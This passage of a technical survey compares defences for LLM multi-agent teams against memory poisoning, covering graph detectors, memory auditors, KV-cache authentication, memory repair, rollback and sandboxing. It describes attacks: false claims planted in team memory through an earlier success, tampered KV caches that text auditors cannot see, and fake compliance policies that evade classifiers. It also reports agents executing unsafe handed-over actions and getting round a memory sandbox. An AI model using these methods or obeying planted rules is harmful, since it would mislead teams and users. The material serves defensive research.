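The main measure is the share of agents that give a wrong answer or behave maliciously, which differs from the attack success rate used elsewhere in this reference. Among Llama 3.1 70B agents connected in a star, with false material in the attackers' memory, this share after three rounds was 50.6% without the defence and 20.2% with it. Among GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a chain and answering commonsense questions, it was 45.9% without the defence and 27.5% with it. Before any discussion, 29.1% of the GPT-4o-mini agents were already wrong, so most of the errors that remained with the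 defence were probably ordinary mistakes.

A detector trained on teams of eight also worked in larger ones. With 65 agents, it reduced the share from 50.8% to 11.5%.

But the defence did not always help. When attackers used hostile tool results against teams running Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of misbehaving agents rose in all four topologies, for example from 16.7% to 25.0% in the star. The detector may have silenced honest agents whose objections would have helped the others, but the results do not show this.

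When agents have distinct roles, cutting a flagged agent's links also blocks useful messages. If the system flags the researcher for repeating the supplier page, the buyer no longer receives the false approval, but it also stops receiving the prices the researcher finds. If the system flags the orchestrator in a star network, the workers receive no further instructions. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) scores individual links as well as agents, which could let a system cut fewer links. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues) criticizes graph detectors for relying on the general meaning of whole sentences, missing telling words and not explaining their results. An operator who learns only that the researcher has a risk score of 0.9 would have to reread its messages to find out why.

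### Separating attackers from the agents they misled

In G-Safeguard, agents are either under attack or not. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, add a category for honest agents that an attacker has persuaded, which they call infected. Let J_i(k) be 1 if agent i's answer in round k is sound and 0 if the attack has succeeded on it. An agent that the attacker doesn't control is infected in round k if

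J_i(0) = 1 and J_i(k) = 0.

If the researcher were hostile and convinced the orchestrator that the supplier was approved, the researcher would be the attacker and the orchestrator would be infected. Silencing only the researcher would leave the orchestrator repeating the claim. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting attackers act for one round before the defence responded. After three rounds, the share of misled agents was higher when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the infected agents, by 11% with poisoned memory and 30% with hostile tool results.

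To distinguish attackers from infected agents, the detector uses each agent's latest statement, how much it has changed since the previous round, and the average of all the agent's statements so far. An attacker tends to argue for the wrong answer from the start, while an infected agent changes its answer. The detector gives each agent one probability of being an attacker and another of being infected.

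It also relies on the fact that someone must have infected an infected agent. During training, the detector pays a penalty for each agent i equal to

P_inf(i) × (1 − a_i)² × (1 − b_i)²,

where P_inf(i) is the probability that i is infected, a_i the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and b_i their highest probability of infection. If the detector thinks an agent is 80% likely to be infected but gives its neighbours only 10% on both counts, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is 90% likely to be an attacker, the penalty drops below 0.01. When the finished detector still finds an infected agent with no suspicious neighbour, it either clears that agent or blames the most suspicious neighbour, depending partly on whether the agent's probability of infection is rising.

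The system then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, duplicating that agent's model, role, memory and tools. Infected agents stay in the team, but a separate model rewrites their replies to remove the false content.

This table gives results after three rounds for teams of randomly connected GPT-4o-mini agents. "Misled" is the share of agents that are wrong or malicious, and "correct" is the share of questions the team got right by majority vote. The last two columns give the defence's token use as a percentage of the team's.

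| Defence | Misled, commonsense questions | Correct, commonsense questions | Misled, poisoned memory | Correct, poisoned memory | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% | 63.3% | 0% | 0% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 68.3% | 18.0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentSafe | 55.6% | 40.0% | 24.3% | 78.3% | 36.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentXposed, redirecting | 55.3% | 46.7% | 27.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% | 205.7% |
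| AgentXposed, expelling | 49.0% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 206.6% |
| Challenger | 45.9% | 51.7% | 28.0% | 71.7% | 52.1% | 7.9% |
| Inspector | 26.9% | 73.1% | 25.5% | 78.7% | 227.1% | 74.9% |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 76.7% | 6.1% | 96.7% | 7.2% | 9.3% |

AgentSafe limits what each agent may read. AgentXposed interrogates agents about their intentions, then redirects or expels any it suspects. In Challenger, agents question one another's answers, and in Inspector, a separate reviewer corrects the messages. Inspector performed nearly as well as INFA-Guard on the commonsense questions, but its reviewer read more than twice as many tokens as the team did.

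INFA-Guard did better than G-Safeguard in both of these tests, though the two tied on school mathematics at 93.3% correct. Most of the accuracy figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions per test. INFA-Guard's 8.4-point lead on the commonsense questions would then be five questions. Zhou and colleagues say that INFA-Guard left the fewest agents misled in every scenario with both models they tried, but with Qwen3-235B and hostile tool results, they report 0.3% of agents misled under AgentSafe and 3.7% under INFA-Guard.

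GPT-4o rewrites the infected replies. It is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents and is prompted to give the correct answer, so some of the lead may come from a better model answering the question rather than from removing the attacker's influence.

Replacement also suits these tests better than it would suit the purchasing team, because agents that all answer the same question are nearly interchangeable. If the system replaced the team's researcher with a copy of the buyer, the team would lose its web research and gain a second agent with access to the payment tool.

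Zhou and colleagues report no results for runs without an attack, so the detector's false alarm rate and its effect on task success in those runs are unknown. The detector needs labelled examples for training. Like G-Safeguard, it can act only after at least one round of discussion, and by then some agents may already have accepted the false claim.

### False claims that return as team experience

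Both graph detectors assume that the false claim comes from an agent in the current discussion. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) studies a malicious agent that plants the claim in an earlier task. The agent has no special access to memory. It helps the team answer the earlier question correctly and adds a false statement about a later one. The system saves the discussion as a success and retrieves it when the later question comes up. The malicious agent can then point to the record and urge the other agents to follow it.

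In the experiments, three agents running GPT-5.4-nano, one of them malicious, discussed multiple-choice questions for two rounds and decided by majority. Each benchmark had 100 target questions, and each target question came after ten others. The plain shared memory stored the full discussion of every question the team answered correctly, and returned the three most similar discussions. Ahn and Chang counted an attack as successful if the team answered correctly without the attack but gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer with it.

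On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the false claim succeeded in 18.1% of cases when the malicious agent only made it in the discussion. It succeeded in 79.5% when the claim came back from memory as part of a past success and the malicious agent referred to it. When the record was in memory but the malicious agent was absent for the target question, the rate was 60.2%. Each question had only two options, so any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, and some of the 18.1% may be ordinary errors.

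The agents sometimes followed a claim they did not believe. In one case, an agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the stored guidance appeared to fit the question. Tests with Gemma 4 31B suggest that the record influenced the honest agents before the malicious agent spoke. After reading it, they gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round. When the malicious agent made the same claim without the record, the average probability was 0.03 in the second round.

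These results are a problem for graph detectors because once the malicious agent has left, the discussion contains misled agents but no attacker whose links could be cut. INFA-Guard's rule that an infected agent must have a suspicious neighbour no longer holds, so INFA-Guard might miss a misled agent or flag an innocent one. The memory attacks in the tests of G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard poisoned the memory of particular attacking agents, which then spread the false claim through messages. The tests did not cover a false record that every agent retrieves from shared memory.

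The attack relies on strong assumptions. The malicious agent knew the later question in advance, and the plain memory used the benchmark's answer key to identify successes. But a milder version could occur in the purchasing team. If a chair order arrives on time, the team may save the whole discussion as a successful purchase, including the statement that the supplier was approved.

### What the memory auditor caught

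Ahn and Chang had GPT-5.4-mini audit the records afterwards. For each target question, it read the records of the three tasks in which the malicious agent had tried to plant the claim, and the record of the target task. These included the retrieved memories and everything the agents wrote. The auditor scored each record for suspicion from 0 to 100 and flagged any above 50. Ahn and Chang counted an attack as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the four records. The table also includes G-Memory, the selective memory whose effect on team performance was discussed earlier.

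| Questions and memory | Claim made directly | Claim returned from memory and invoked | The same, after auditing | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, plain | 18.1% | 79.5% | 45.8% | 83% |
| Misconceptions, G-Memory | 25.3% | 34.2% | 17.7% | 79% |
| Medicine, plain | 11.9% | 79.1% | 67.2% | 67% |
| Medicine, G-Memory | 10.5% | 39.5% | 27.6% | 76% |
| Reasoning, plain | 3.6% | 32.5% | 15.7% | 83% |
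| Reasoning, G-Memory | 2.5% | 22.2% | 7.4% | 81% |

The auditor did worst on medical questions, where it could rarely tell from the discussion alone that a specialised claim was false. It did better on reasoning questions, because the other agents' working contradicted the false claim. A claim that a supplier has been approved is more like the medical case, because the auditor cannot establish by reasoning about the message whether the purchasing department approved anyone.

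The figures after auditing are also optimistic, because they count an alarm on the target task as if it had prevented the wrong answer, even though the auditor read that task after the team had answered. Only an alarm on an earlier task could have kept the false record out of memory. With plain memory, the auditor raised such an alarm in 33.7% of the sequences on misconceptions and 3.0% of those on medicine.

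The study gives no false alarm rate because the auditor read only sequences that contained an attack. An auditor that flagged every record would have reduced attack success to zero in this test. The choice of what to audit also relied on knowing which tasks the attacker had used. An operator without that knowledge would have to audit all eleven tasks, with more chances of a false alarm.

### Selective memory as a defence

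G-Memory reduced attack success more than the auditor did on misconceptions and medicine, without delaying or blocking any messages. When there was no attack, teams using G-Memory scored 2 points lower than teams with plain memory on reasoning and 4 points lower on misconceptions, but 9 points higher on medicine. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, so these differences could be due to chance. With Gemma, teams using G-Memory scored 3 points higher on reasoning and the same on the other two sets. There is no clear sign that G-Memory reduces accuracy.

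G-Memory's main advantage was that it retrieved poisoned records less often, in 51% to 58% of the sequences that had stored one, compared with 87% to 100% for plain memory. This may be partly because G-Memory returned one past discussion and three general lessons, while plain memory returned three whole discussions. Retrieving only one discussion from plain memory might have given some of the same protection, but the study did not test this.

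G-Memory was not designed to detect false claims, and it protected teams running on Gemma less well. The attack on those teams succeeded in 49% to 53% of cases with G-Memory, compared with 88% to 93% with plain memory. For each set of questions in the table, claims returned from memory succeeded least often when both defences were in use. However, the auditor's false alarm rate is missing, so it is hard to judge how much its contribution to that improvement is worth.

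### Messages that no text auditor can read

Agents in some experimental systems exchange more than text. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. One agent can pass this cache to another that runs the same model. The recipient then continues from the sender's internal state without needing a written summary.

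Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested a system in which specialist agents each held part of the evidence for a question and sent a coordinator a short written statement and their KV cache. With Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the specialists sent only text. That gap could be chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. Passing the caches was also faster, at an estimated 2.4 seconds per question instead of 3.0, although it meant moving about 279 megabytes each time.

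A verifier in this team can read the specialists' written statements but not their caches, so an attacker can change a cache and leave a plausible statement in place. When Brito and Baquero replaced part of one specialist's cache with random values, accuracy fell to about zero. Filtering specialists by their written statements did not detect such changes. Even without an attack, filtering reduced exact answers from 33.8% to 30.8% and increased the time per question to 4.5 seconds.

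Checking the caches for unusually large values caught crude tampering but missed changes designed to keep those values in the normal range, including one that reduced the share of exact answers from 32.3% to 7.7%.

Authenticating the caches worked better. The sender attaches a cryptographic code that covers its identity, the session, the written statement and a fingerprint of the cache. The recipient rejects any cache that no longer matches its code. In replayed tests, this check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. When the coordinator discarded the rejected caches and used the rest, it again answered 33.8% of the questions exactly right.

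Like the signatures on memory entries, the code does not prove that the contents are true. A compromised specialist can produce a harmful cache with a valid code. If an honest researcher's cache contained the false supplier approval but the researcher's written statement mentioned only the price, a text auditor would miss the approval.

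## Resetting and repairing memory

When a false claim passes every check, someone has to remove it from memory. Suppose the buyer has ordered from the falsely approved supplier and the user asks why. Before repairing the team's memory, the operator has to work out that the memory, not the model, caused the mistake.

### Was it the memory or the model?

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied failures that look like a fault in the model. They built a team of three agents that looked up company policies, summarised them and wrote a report for executives. All three agents read a shared store of 90 genuine documents, to which they added a fake policy. The fake policy led agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid. It read like ordinary compliance text, and a classifier trained to detect memory poisoning flagged none of its 70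 versions. The fake policy increased violations in 65 of the 70 cases.

The researchers then tested three existing failure-tracing methods on 64 cases in which a fake policy had caused the harm. The first method wrongly attributed all 64 failures to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32, correctly, to memory, and the third gave an ambiguous answer every time. The paper's abstract includes only the first method's result.

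An operator who blames the model may retrain or replace it and leave the fake policy in the memory store. Ahad and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that does this repeatedly while the violations keep returning, but they did not retrain a model to test the idea. They tried the fake policies on five models, and the share of outputs with a forbidden identifier rose by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points, so replacing the model would probably not have helped. They also cite Microsoft's 31 companies as organisations caught in this cycle, but those companies were trying to plant the memories.

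Their causal test changes the memory and runs the task again:

1. Run the task several times with the memory intact, and check that the harm recurs in most runs.
2. Remove the entry that agents retrieve most often, and run the task again.
3. If the harm stops, that entry is the cause. Otherwise, put it back and remove the next one.

If the harm continues whichever entry is removed, the model is more likely to be the cause. The test found the right entry in 21 of 25 attacks, or 21 of 24 excluding one in which the harm did not recur. It flagged no entry in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true false alarm rate could be as high as 19%. The researchers ran the experiment six times, adjusting it along the way, and reported the last run as definitive. Two earlier runs had one false alarm each. A tool that looked for suspicious content found none of the fake policies.

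In the other three attacks, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the fake policy was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the team's stored outputs. The test can also miss a cause that is spread over several entries. If four of the purchasing team's notes list the supplier as approved, removing any one leaves three that still do.

Searching a store of 91 documents this way, with three runs per test, can take up to 276 runs of the entire team. Testing the most frequently retrieved entries first usually shortens the search, because several agents must retrieve an entry for it to mislead them. The same study found that agents with very different questions retrieved each fake policy it examined, but not the genuine documents. If a store held the user's $500 rule, that rule might raise a false alarm, because every agent should retrieve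 it too.

### Six ways to repair memory

Once the operator knows that memory is at fault, the options run roughly from the least to the most destructive:

| Action | What the operator must know first | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one entry | Which entry is false | That entry |
| Delete everything derived from it | Which later entries drew on it | Those entries, including any true content |
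| Let entries expire | How long entries stay useful | All old entries, true or false |
| Roll back to a saved version | When the false entry arrived | Everything stored since then |
| Restart one agent | Which agent is misled | Its private history and unfinished work |
| Restart the team | Which starting state is clean | Every agent's history and unfinished work |

### Deleting an entry and its copies

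Deleting the researcher's note about the supplier does not delete any summary that repeats it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much such copies matter in single agents. They planted random codes in old conversations, asked the system to forget them, and then tried to get the agent to reveal them.

When memory held only the original messages, deleting them cut the share of codes the agent revealed from 79% to zero with Gemma 3 12B and from 70% to zero with GPT-4o-mini. When memory also held summaries of key facts, deleting only the originals had no detectable effect. Gemma revealed 21% of the codes with or without the deletion, and GPT-4o-mini revealed 20% without it and 22% with it. These rates were low because the summaries had already left out most of the codes.

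Three other deletion modes also changed the summaries, either by writing a new summary from the cleaned conversation, removing the code from every copy, or replacing it with a redaction marker. All three reduced the rate at which agents revealed the code to zero. However, the deletion tests used only 50 sets of conversations and counted a code as revealed only if the agent repeated it exactly. A false approval is harder to remove because it can survive as a paraphrase such as "our usual supplier".

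Finding the copies requires provenance records, and deleting all of them can destroy a lot of useful memory. A simpler rule is to delete everything from an untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, compares seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 hostile entries. Each procedure gets the score

H(e, u) × r,

where e measures how much of the hostile material is gone, u how much useful memory remains, and r how well the store resists the material's return. H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either value is zero. Wiping the store therefore scores zero, as does leaving it alone. Deleting by source did best, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. The format's developers ran this test on their own reference store. Deleting by source would also cost the purchasing team its web prices.

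Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a repair that deletes less. While the agent works, the system records which memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers depend on which. After someone identifies the faulty memories F, the system follows these links to A₀, the set of everything that might depend on them. It keeps an affected claim or plan v if

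S(v) contains at least one item outside F ∪ A₀,

where S(v) is the evidence recorded for v. The user's messages do not count as evidence here, because a request can start a step without confirming it. The system then deletes the faulty memories, quarantines unsupported ones that still carry specific details from them, and repeats only the steps the final answer needs.

The paper acknowledges that the rule is lenient, because one unaffected source can be enough to keep a whole plan. A plan to buy chairs for $480 from the false supplier would be kept if it also cited an unaffected price list, even though the list contains no information about approval.

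Wang and colleagues tested the repair on 150 single-agent cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The repair produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It also kept all the harmless memories and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after the model-directed repair, which repeated more of the work. On 50 cases adapted from longer tasks, the repair recovered 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next-best method, and 5.9% of failures returned. The repair method was given the diagnosis in these tests, so results in real use would also depend on finding the right memory.

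An agent's statement that it has deleted something is poor evidence that it has. *MemSecBench* (2026) judges a repair by comparing the memory before and after it, and disregards both the agent's statements and the record of delete commands. To pass, the repair must remove the false entry, correct it or mark it invalid, and must keep every required harmless memory, though the wording may change. The comparison covers summaries and linked notes but not hidden caches.

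### Letting entries expire

With expiry, the system deletes an entry after a fixed time or when enough newer ones have arrived, so it can remove errors that nobody has noticed. However, the $500 rule would be among the first entries deleted unless the program pinned it.

Memory entries also have to expire quickly to prevent much harm. Ahad and colleagues followed 14 of their most effective fake policies over 20 simulated sessions with four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a violation had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value and stayed there. A claim can also outlast its expiry date if agents keep copying it into new entries with new dates.

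### Rolling back to a saved version

A rollback requires the operator to know when the false entry arrived, but not where it has spread since. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a complete copy of an agent's long-term memory after every write. The operator can pick a version by number or describe the change to undo in ordinary language. In the second case, the system looks for the matching version by searching short descriptions of what changed each time. After the rollback, the agent can read only the restored version.

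Some products offer more limited versions of this. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI can restore earlier versions of individual memories if the user supplies the version's identifier. Google's agent development kit can rewind a session, but not information stored for the user or the whole application. OpenAI's toolkit can remove recent items from a session's history. Su and colleagues report that, in tests on long conversations, agents with ChronoMem were better at answering as if later updates had never happened than agents that relied on prompts or retrieval alone.

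If the false approval arrived on Monday and the user changed the delivery address on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's memory would lose the new address. To keep the address, a system could restore that clean version and then replay the later events without the false approval. Lin and colleagues describe a method of this kind, but it requires software that can replay a run under controlled conditions.

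Restoring an earlier version of memory does not recover money the buyer has spent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes between restoring stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects rarer still. The purchasing team would have to cancel the order and request a refund, and the supplier might refuse.

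### How often agents would need restarting

Restarting an agent removes a false claim from its context window even if nobody knows where the claim is. The orchestrator might mislead the agent again, however, so the timing of restarts matters. A simple model gives a rough idea:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − (γ + ρ)i.

Here, i is the share of agents that are misled, β the rate at which a misled agent misleads others, γ the rate at which agents recover on their own, and ρ the rate at which the operator resets them. The model is illustrative, and its numbers were not measured. It assumes a large team in which any agent may talk to any other, so it fits a team of three poorly.

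When only a few agents are misled, 1 − i is close to 1, so their number shrinks if γ + ρ is greater than β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 per hour, ρ must exceed 0.4, which means resetting each agent more often than every 2.5 hours. Suppose the operator cannot tell which agents are misled and resets all of them, and each reset costs 15 minutes of rebuilding context. At ρ = 0.4, the team loses 0.25 out of every 2.75 hours, or about 9% of its time. Other rates give these results:

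| Resets per agent per working hour | Agents misled in the long run | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0%, but very slowly | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 13% |

At exactly 0.4, about 2% of the agents would still be misled after 100 hours. At 0.6, once only a few misled agents were left, their number would halve roughly every 3.5 hours. Knowing which agents are misled would save most of the lost time, because the operator could leave the others alone. INFA-Guard tries to identify the misled agents, but any it misses keep running.

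Resets cannot clear the team if the claim is also in shared memory. Let δ be the rate at which unaffected agents pick up the claim from there. Then

di/dt = βi(1 − i) + δ(1 − i) − (γ + ρ)i.

Even when no agents are misled (i = 0), the right-hand side equals δ, so the number of misled agents starts to rise again. With δ = 0.1 and 0.6 resets an hour, about 24% of the agents would be misled in the long run. Doubling the resets to 1.2 an hour would reduce this to about 10%, but the team would lose 23% of its time.

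The operator therefore has to clean the shared store before restarting the agents, and stop them from writing to it in the meantime, because an agent that still has the claim in its context window could save it again. Files need the same treatment. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that persistent files and application data can connect runs that do not overlap in time. They found one benchmark whose scoring program reused a workspace for separate attempts at a task, so one attempt could overwrite files from another.

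### Spread and recovery in simulations

The simple model resembles the one in Gu, Zheng and colleagues' *Agent Smith* (2024), where pairs of agents chatted about images from their memories. One manipulated image, planted in one agent's memory, reached nearly all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues described the spread by

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc,

where c is the share of agents carrying the image. The division by 2 is there because only the agent asking the question can pass the image on, and half the agents ask in each round. Spread dies out when β ≤ 2γ. They proposed this threshold as a test for defences but left open how to build one that meets it.

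Agents in this simulation recovered when newer images pushed the hostile one out of memory. If an agent has room for ten images and receives a new one every second round, an image stays for about 20 rounds. That makes γ roughly 0.05, so expiry alone would stop the spread only if β were 0.1 or less, but an image designed to spread can have a β close to 1.

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in the same kind of simulation, where the defender controlled four of the 128 agents. These four checked their own conversations for harmful output. When they found some, they produced a harmless "cure" image that memory searches ranked above the hostile one, and the other agents passed the cure around. Wu and colleagues show that the team fully recovers if the cure converts infected agents faster than the hostile image converts cured ones.

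With Cowpox, 0% to 3% of the agents were misbehaving at round 50, compared with 94% to 99% without it. But the agents recovered late. At the peak, 55% to 78% were misbehaving at once, and by round 32, 84% to 92% had misbehaved at some point. In a purchasing team, agents could place many bad orders before they recovered. With 16 defended agents instead of four, the peak fell to around 40%.

Cowpox discards very little memory, and in a system without an attack it had almost no effect on the quality of the agents' answers. But it cannot fully restore information lost during the cure, and the agents' conversations can become monotonous as they keep sharing the same few cure images. Agents with smaller memories forgot the hostile image sooner, which lowered the peak of infection, but they also forgot the cure, so more of them became infected at some point. The simulation used an old image-reading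 model and images tuned to rank highly in memory searches. A written correction, such as "the purchasing department has not approved this supplier", might not rank above the false claim.

*Collective Loss of Control* extends the comparison with epidemics to agents that hand over unfinished work. In its simplest form, the average number of agents that one misled agent goes on to mislead is

R₀ = λq/γ,

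where λ is the rate of hand-overs, q the chance that the recipient adopts the unsafe plan, and γ the rate at which agents recover or someone contains them. The model counts a reset as containment, because it does not show that the agent can correct itself, and a restarted agent can be misled again. If R₀ is below 1, one misled agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − R₀) misled agents in total, including itself.

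To estimate how readily agents adopt such plans, the researchers told four models to continue an unsafe task that another model had begun, with the harmful action ready to run. The models carried out the action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios. They did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, and in 10% to 90% of cases when they received the harmful request directly.

Suppose a misled agent makes one hand-over an hour. If q is 0.4 and the agent stays misled for two hours, R₀ is 0.8 and the average outbreak involves five agents. If q is 0.95, someone would have to contain the agent within about 63 minutes to keep R₀ below 1. The experiment covered only one hand-over at a time and did not measure how often agents hand over work, how quickly they recover or how well resets contain the problem, so it cannot confirm the threshold for a real team.

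### What a restarted team should keep

A full restart would make the purchasing team search for every product again and might lose the $500 rule. A more selective restart gives the agents a short record containing the user's rules and the facts that someone has verified:

| Item in the old memory | What the new record contains |
|---|---|
| The user's rules and changes | The user's own messages, word for word |
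| Prices and delivery times | Figures that the researcher has checked again at the source |
| The supplier's approval | Nothing, unless the purchasing department confirms it |
| Orders already placed | The entries in the supplier's or the bank's records |
| An order the buyer was about to place | Nothing, so the buyer has to decide again |

Leaving the planned tool call out of the record may matter most. Wu and colleagues at Tencent cut the records of unfinished tasks short at different points before handing them over. One model did harm in 6 of 22 cases when the shortened record included a complete tool call, and in none of 38 when it ended in the middle of reasoning or text. The researchers did not vary the tool call separately from the rest of the record, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that the tool call caused the harm. They recommend checking any action against the current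 user's authority when work resumes, since an earlier agent's plan does not grant permission.

Keeping the old memory in an archive that agents cannot read would let the operator recover a true fact later. It would also preserve the original entries needed for a causal test.

The closest evidence on task success after a selective reset comes from single agents. When Fei and colleagues tested their gate on replayed sessions, an agent that kept only the user's messages completed almost as many tasks as one with its full history. This suggests that a short record can be enough when the agent can look up the rest. Wang and colleagues' repair also kept useful memory while correcting most answers, but it repaired a recorded run and did not restart an agent from scratch. Neither experiment included a team, whose agents would also have to work out which parts of the job the others had finished.

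## Comparing defences on the same tasks

Several defences stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but these results don't show which defence is best because the tests differed. For example, MAPLE-Guard protected teams of eight agents from poisoned records of tool use, while MemLineage protected a single agent that had summarised a hostile document. The two tests also used different models.

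### Why separate results cannot be ranked

Studies differ in who they treat as the attacker. In one evaluation in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), the attacker is the user. Most other studies of agent memory assume that the user is trusted and the attacker is an outsider. A defence that stores only the user's own words could do well in those studies but would be useless in that evaluation.

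The studies also differ in their measures and harmless tasks. *MemPoison* compares runs with and without a poisoned entry, using ten models and 1,227 cases. The shadow-memory evaluation uses 70 of its 88 harmless tasks for training. Only 18 remain for measuring success on such tasks, so a single task changes the result by more than five percentage points. Bhowmik used no attacks, so those results show the drawbacks of the defence but not how well it protects against attacks.

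The attack success rate without a defence also limits how much a defence can achieve. If attacks succeed 85% of the time against one undefended model and 15% against another, a perfect defence lowers the rate by 85 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second. Comparing defences within a single study avoids most of these problems. Two studies from 2026 each compare several memory defences this way, but both use a single agent.

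### Six defences at different points

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested an office agent over four sessions and wiped its conversation history between them. In the first session, the agent searched company documents for rules and saved what it found, including a false rule about copying emails to an outside address. Two harmless sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to send a project email, and the attack succeeded if the agent also sent it to the attacker.

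Leong ran nine models with publicly available weights 40 times under each condition. The attack had succeeded against all nine in an earlier screening, so the experiment measures the effect of defences on vulnerable models, not how common the vulnerability is. Two of the models behaved differently on a freshly started machine. Against the other seven, the attack succeeded in 99.6% of runs without a defence.

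Two defences filtered the user's request, one by removing irrelevant parts and the other by looking for signs of an attack. The attack still succeeded in every run with the seven models. The false rule arrived through a document search, so neither filter received it, and a better filter in the same position would fail too.

Two more defences, a classifier built from 60 examples and a small language model, checked the documents that the search returned. Both received the false rule and let it through every time, probably because it resembled an ordinary compliance memo. A somewhat larger model also missed it. But when Leong showed the memo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless documents. Checking the returned documents can therefore work, but the first two defences were too weak to do it. The evidence for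 the stronger models is limited because the harmless documents came from a pool of ten and Leong did not test these models as part of a working agent.

None of the six defences checked what the agent saved, and the false rule entered memory in every attacked run. The study therefore provides no evidence on checks on entries as they are saved, such as MAPLE-Guard's.

The fifth defence added security rules to the system prompt, including one against emailing any address the user had not given in the current session. All seven models broke that rule in every run. In a separate test with a similar rule, GPT-5.1 obeyed in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none, so the effectiveness of this defence depends heavily on the model.

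The sixth, Memory Sandbox, removes the agent's tool for reading saved entries, but the agent can still save entries and list their names. Attack success fell to zero with all seven models. The sandbox blocks the agent from reading any entry, so it doesn't have to detect hostile ones.

### What Memory Sandbox costs

Leong reports 100% benign task success both with and without the sandbox, and an earlier version of the paper described this as zero cost. In these attack-free runs, the agent drafted one email in a single session and had nothing earlier to remember, so the sandbox could hardly have lowered the score by removing a tool the task never needed. The corrected version states that the task needs no recall and that Leong did not measure the sandbox's effect on task success when recall is needed.

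The attacked runs give some idea of how the defence can interfere with ordinary tasks. Two of the nine models could see the name of the saved rule but not its contents, and invented a harmless rule in all 40 runs. This stopped the attack only because the invented rule did not contain the attacker's address. A buyer that invented a delivery address in the same way would send the chairs to the wrong place. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, never tried to send the user's email in its 40 attacked runs. It stopped after receiving an instruction to use the missing tool.

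The sandbox also leaves other routes open. Three models on Amazon's hosting service found the false rule again by searching the documents, and the attack succeeded in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 carried out the attack in 74 of 99 runs without the reading tool. When Leong also removed document search, neither GPT-5.1 nor GPT-4.1-mini carried out the attack in any of 905 runs. Keeping the reading tool but having it report that nothing was stored also worked, and neither model searched the documents in any of 295 runs. Leong collected these sandbox results before fixing a bug in how agents saved memories, so the exact rates are uncertain.

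A milder defence leaves memory readable but removes instructions about where to send mail and any email addresses that do not appear in the user's current message. It stopped the attack with all three models for which Leong reports results. Leong calls it a proof of concept, since an attacker could disguise the address. The defence would presumably also remove a genuine address the user had supplied the week before.

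### The Trojan Hippo test

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for testing memory defences. First, the attack must be realistic, so the user is honest and the attacker can email the user but cannot write to memory directly. Second, the attacker must adapt. A program writes eight versions of the attack at a time, tries them on the defended agent and improves the most promising ones, for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then test the best version on new cases. Third, tests must measure lost capabilities separately. The benchmark does this with seven kinds of ordinary task, which differ in whether the agent must remember something, read the inbox or send an email.

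The agent is an email assistant with one of four types of memory. After the hostile email arrives, the assistant goes through 100 harmless sessions before the user mentions private information that the attacker wants. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory.

Das and colleagues tested four defences:

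- **User messages only:** the system stores what the user wrote, but not the assistant's answers or tool results.
- **No writing after reading email:** once the assistant opens the inbox, it saves nothing more in that session.
- **Short entries:** the system limits each stored entry to 80 characters, which may split or cut off the attack.
- **Blocked sending:** the system labels anything saved after the assistant reads email as untrusted. The assistant cannot send email in a session where it has opened the inbox or retrieved an untrusted entry.

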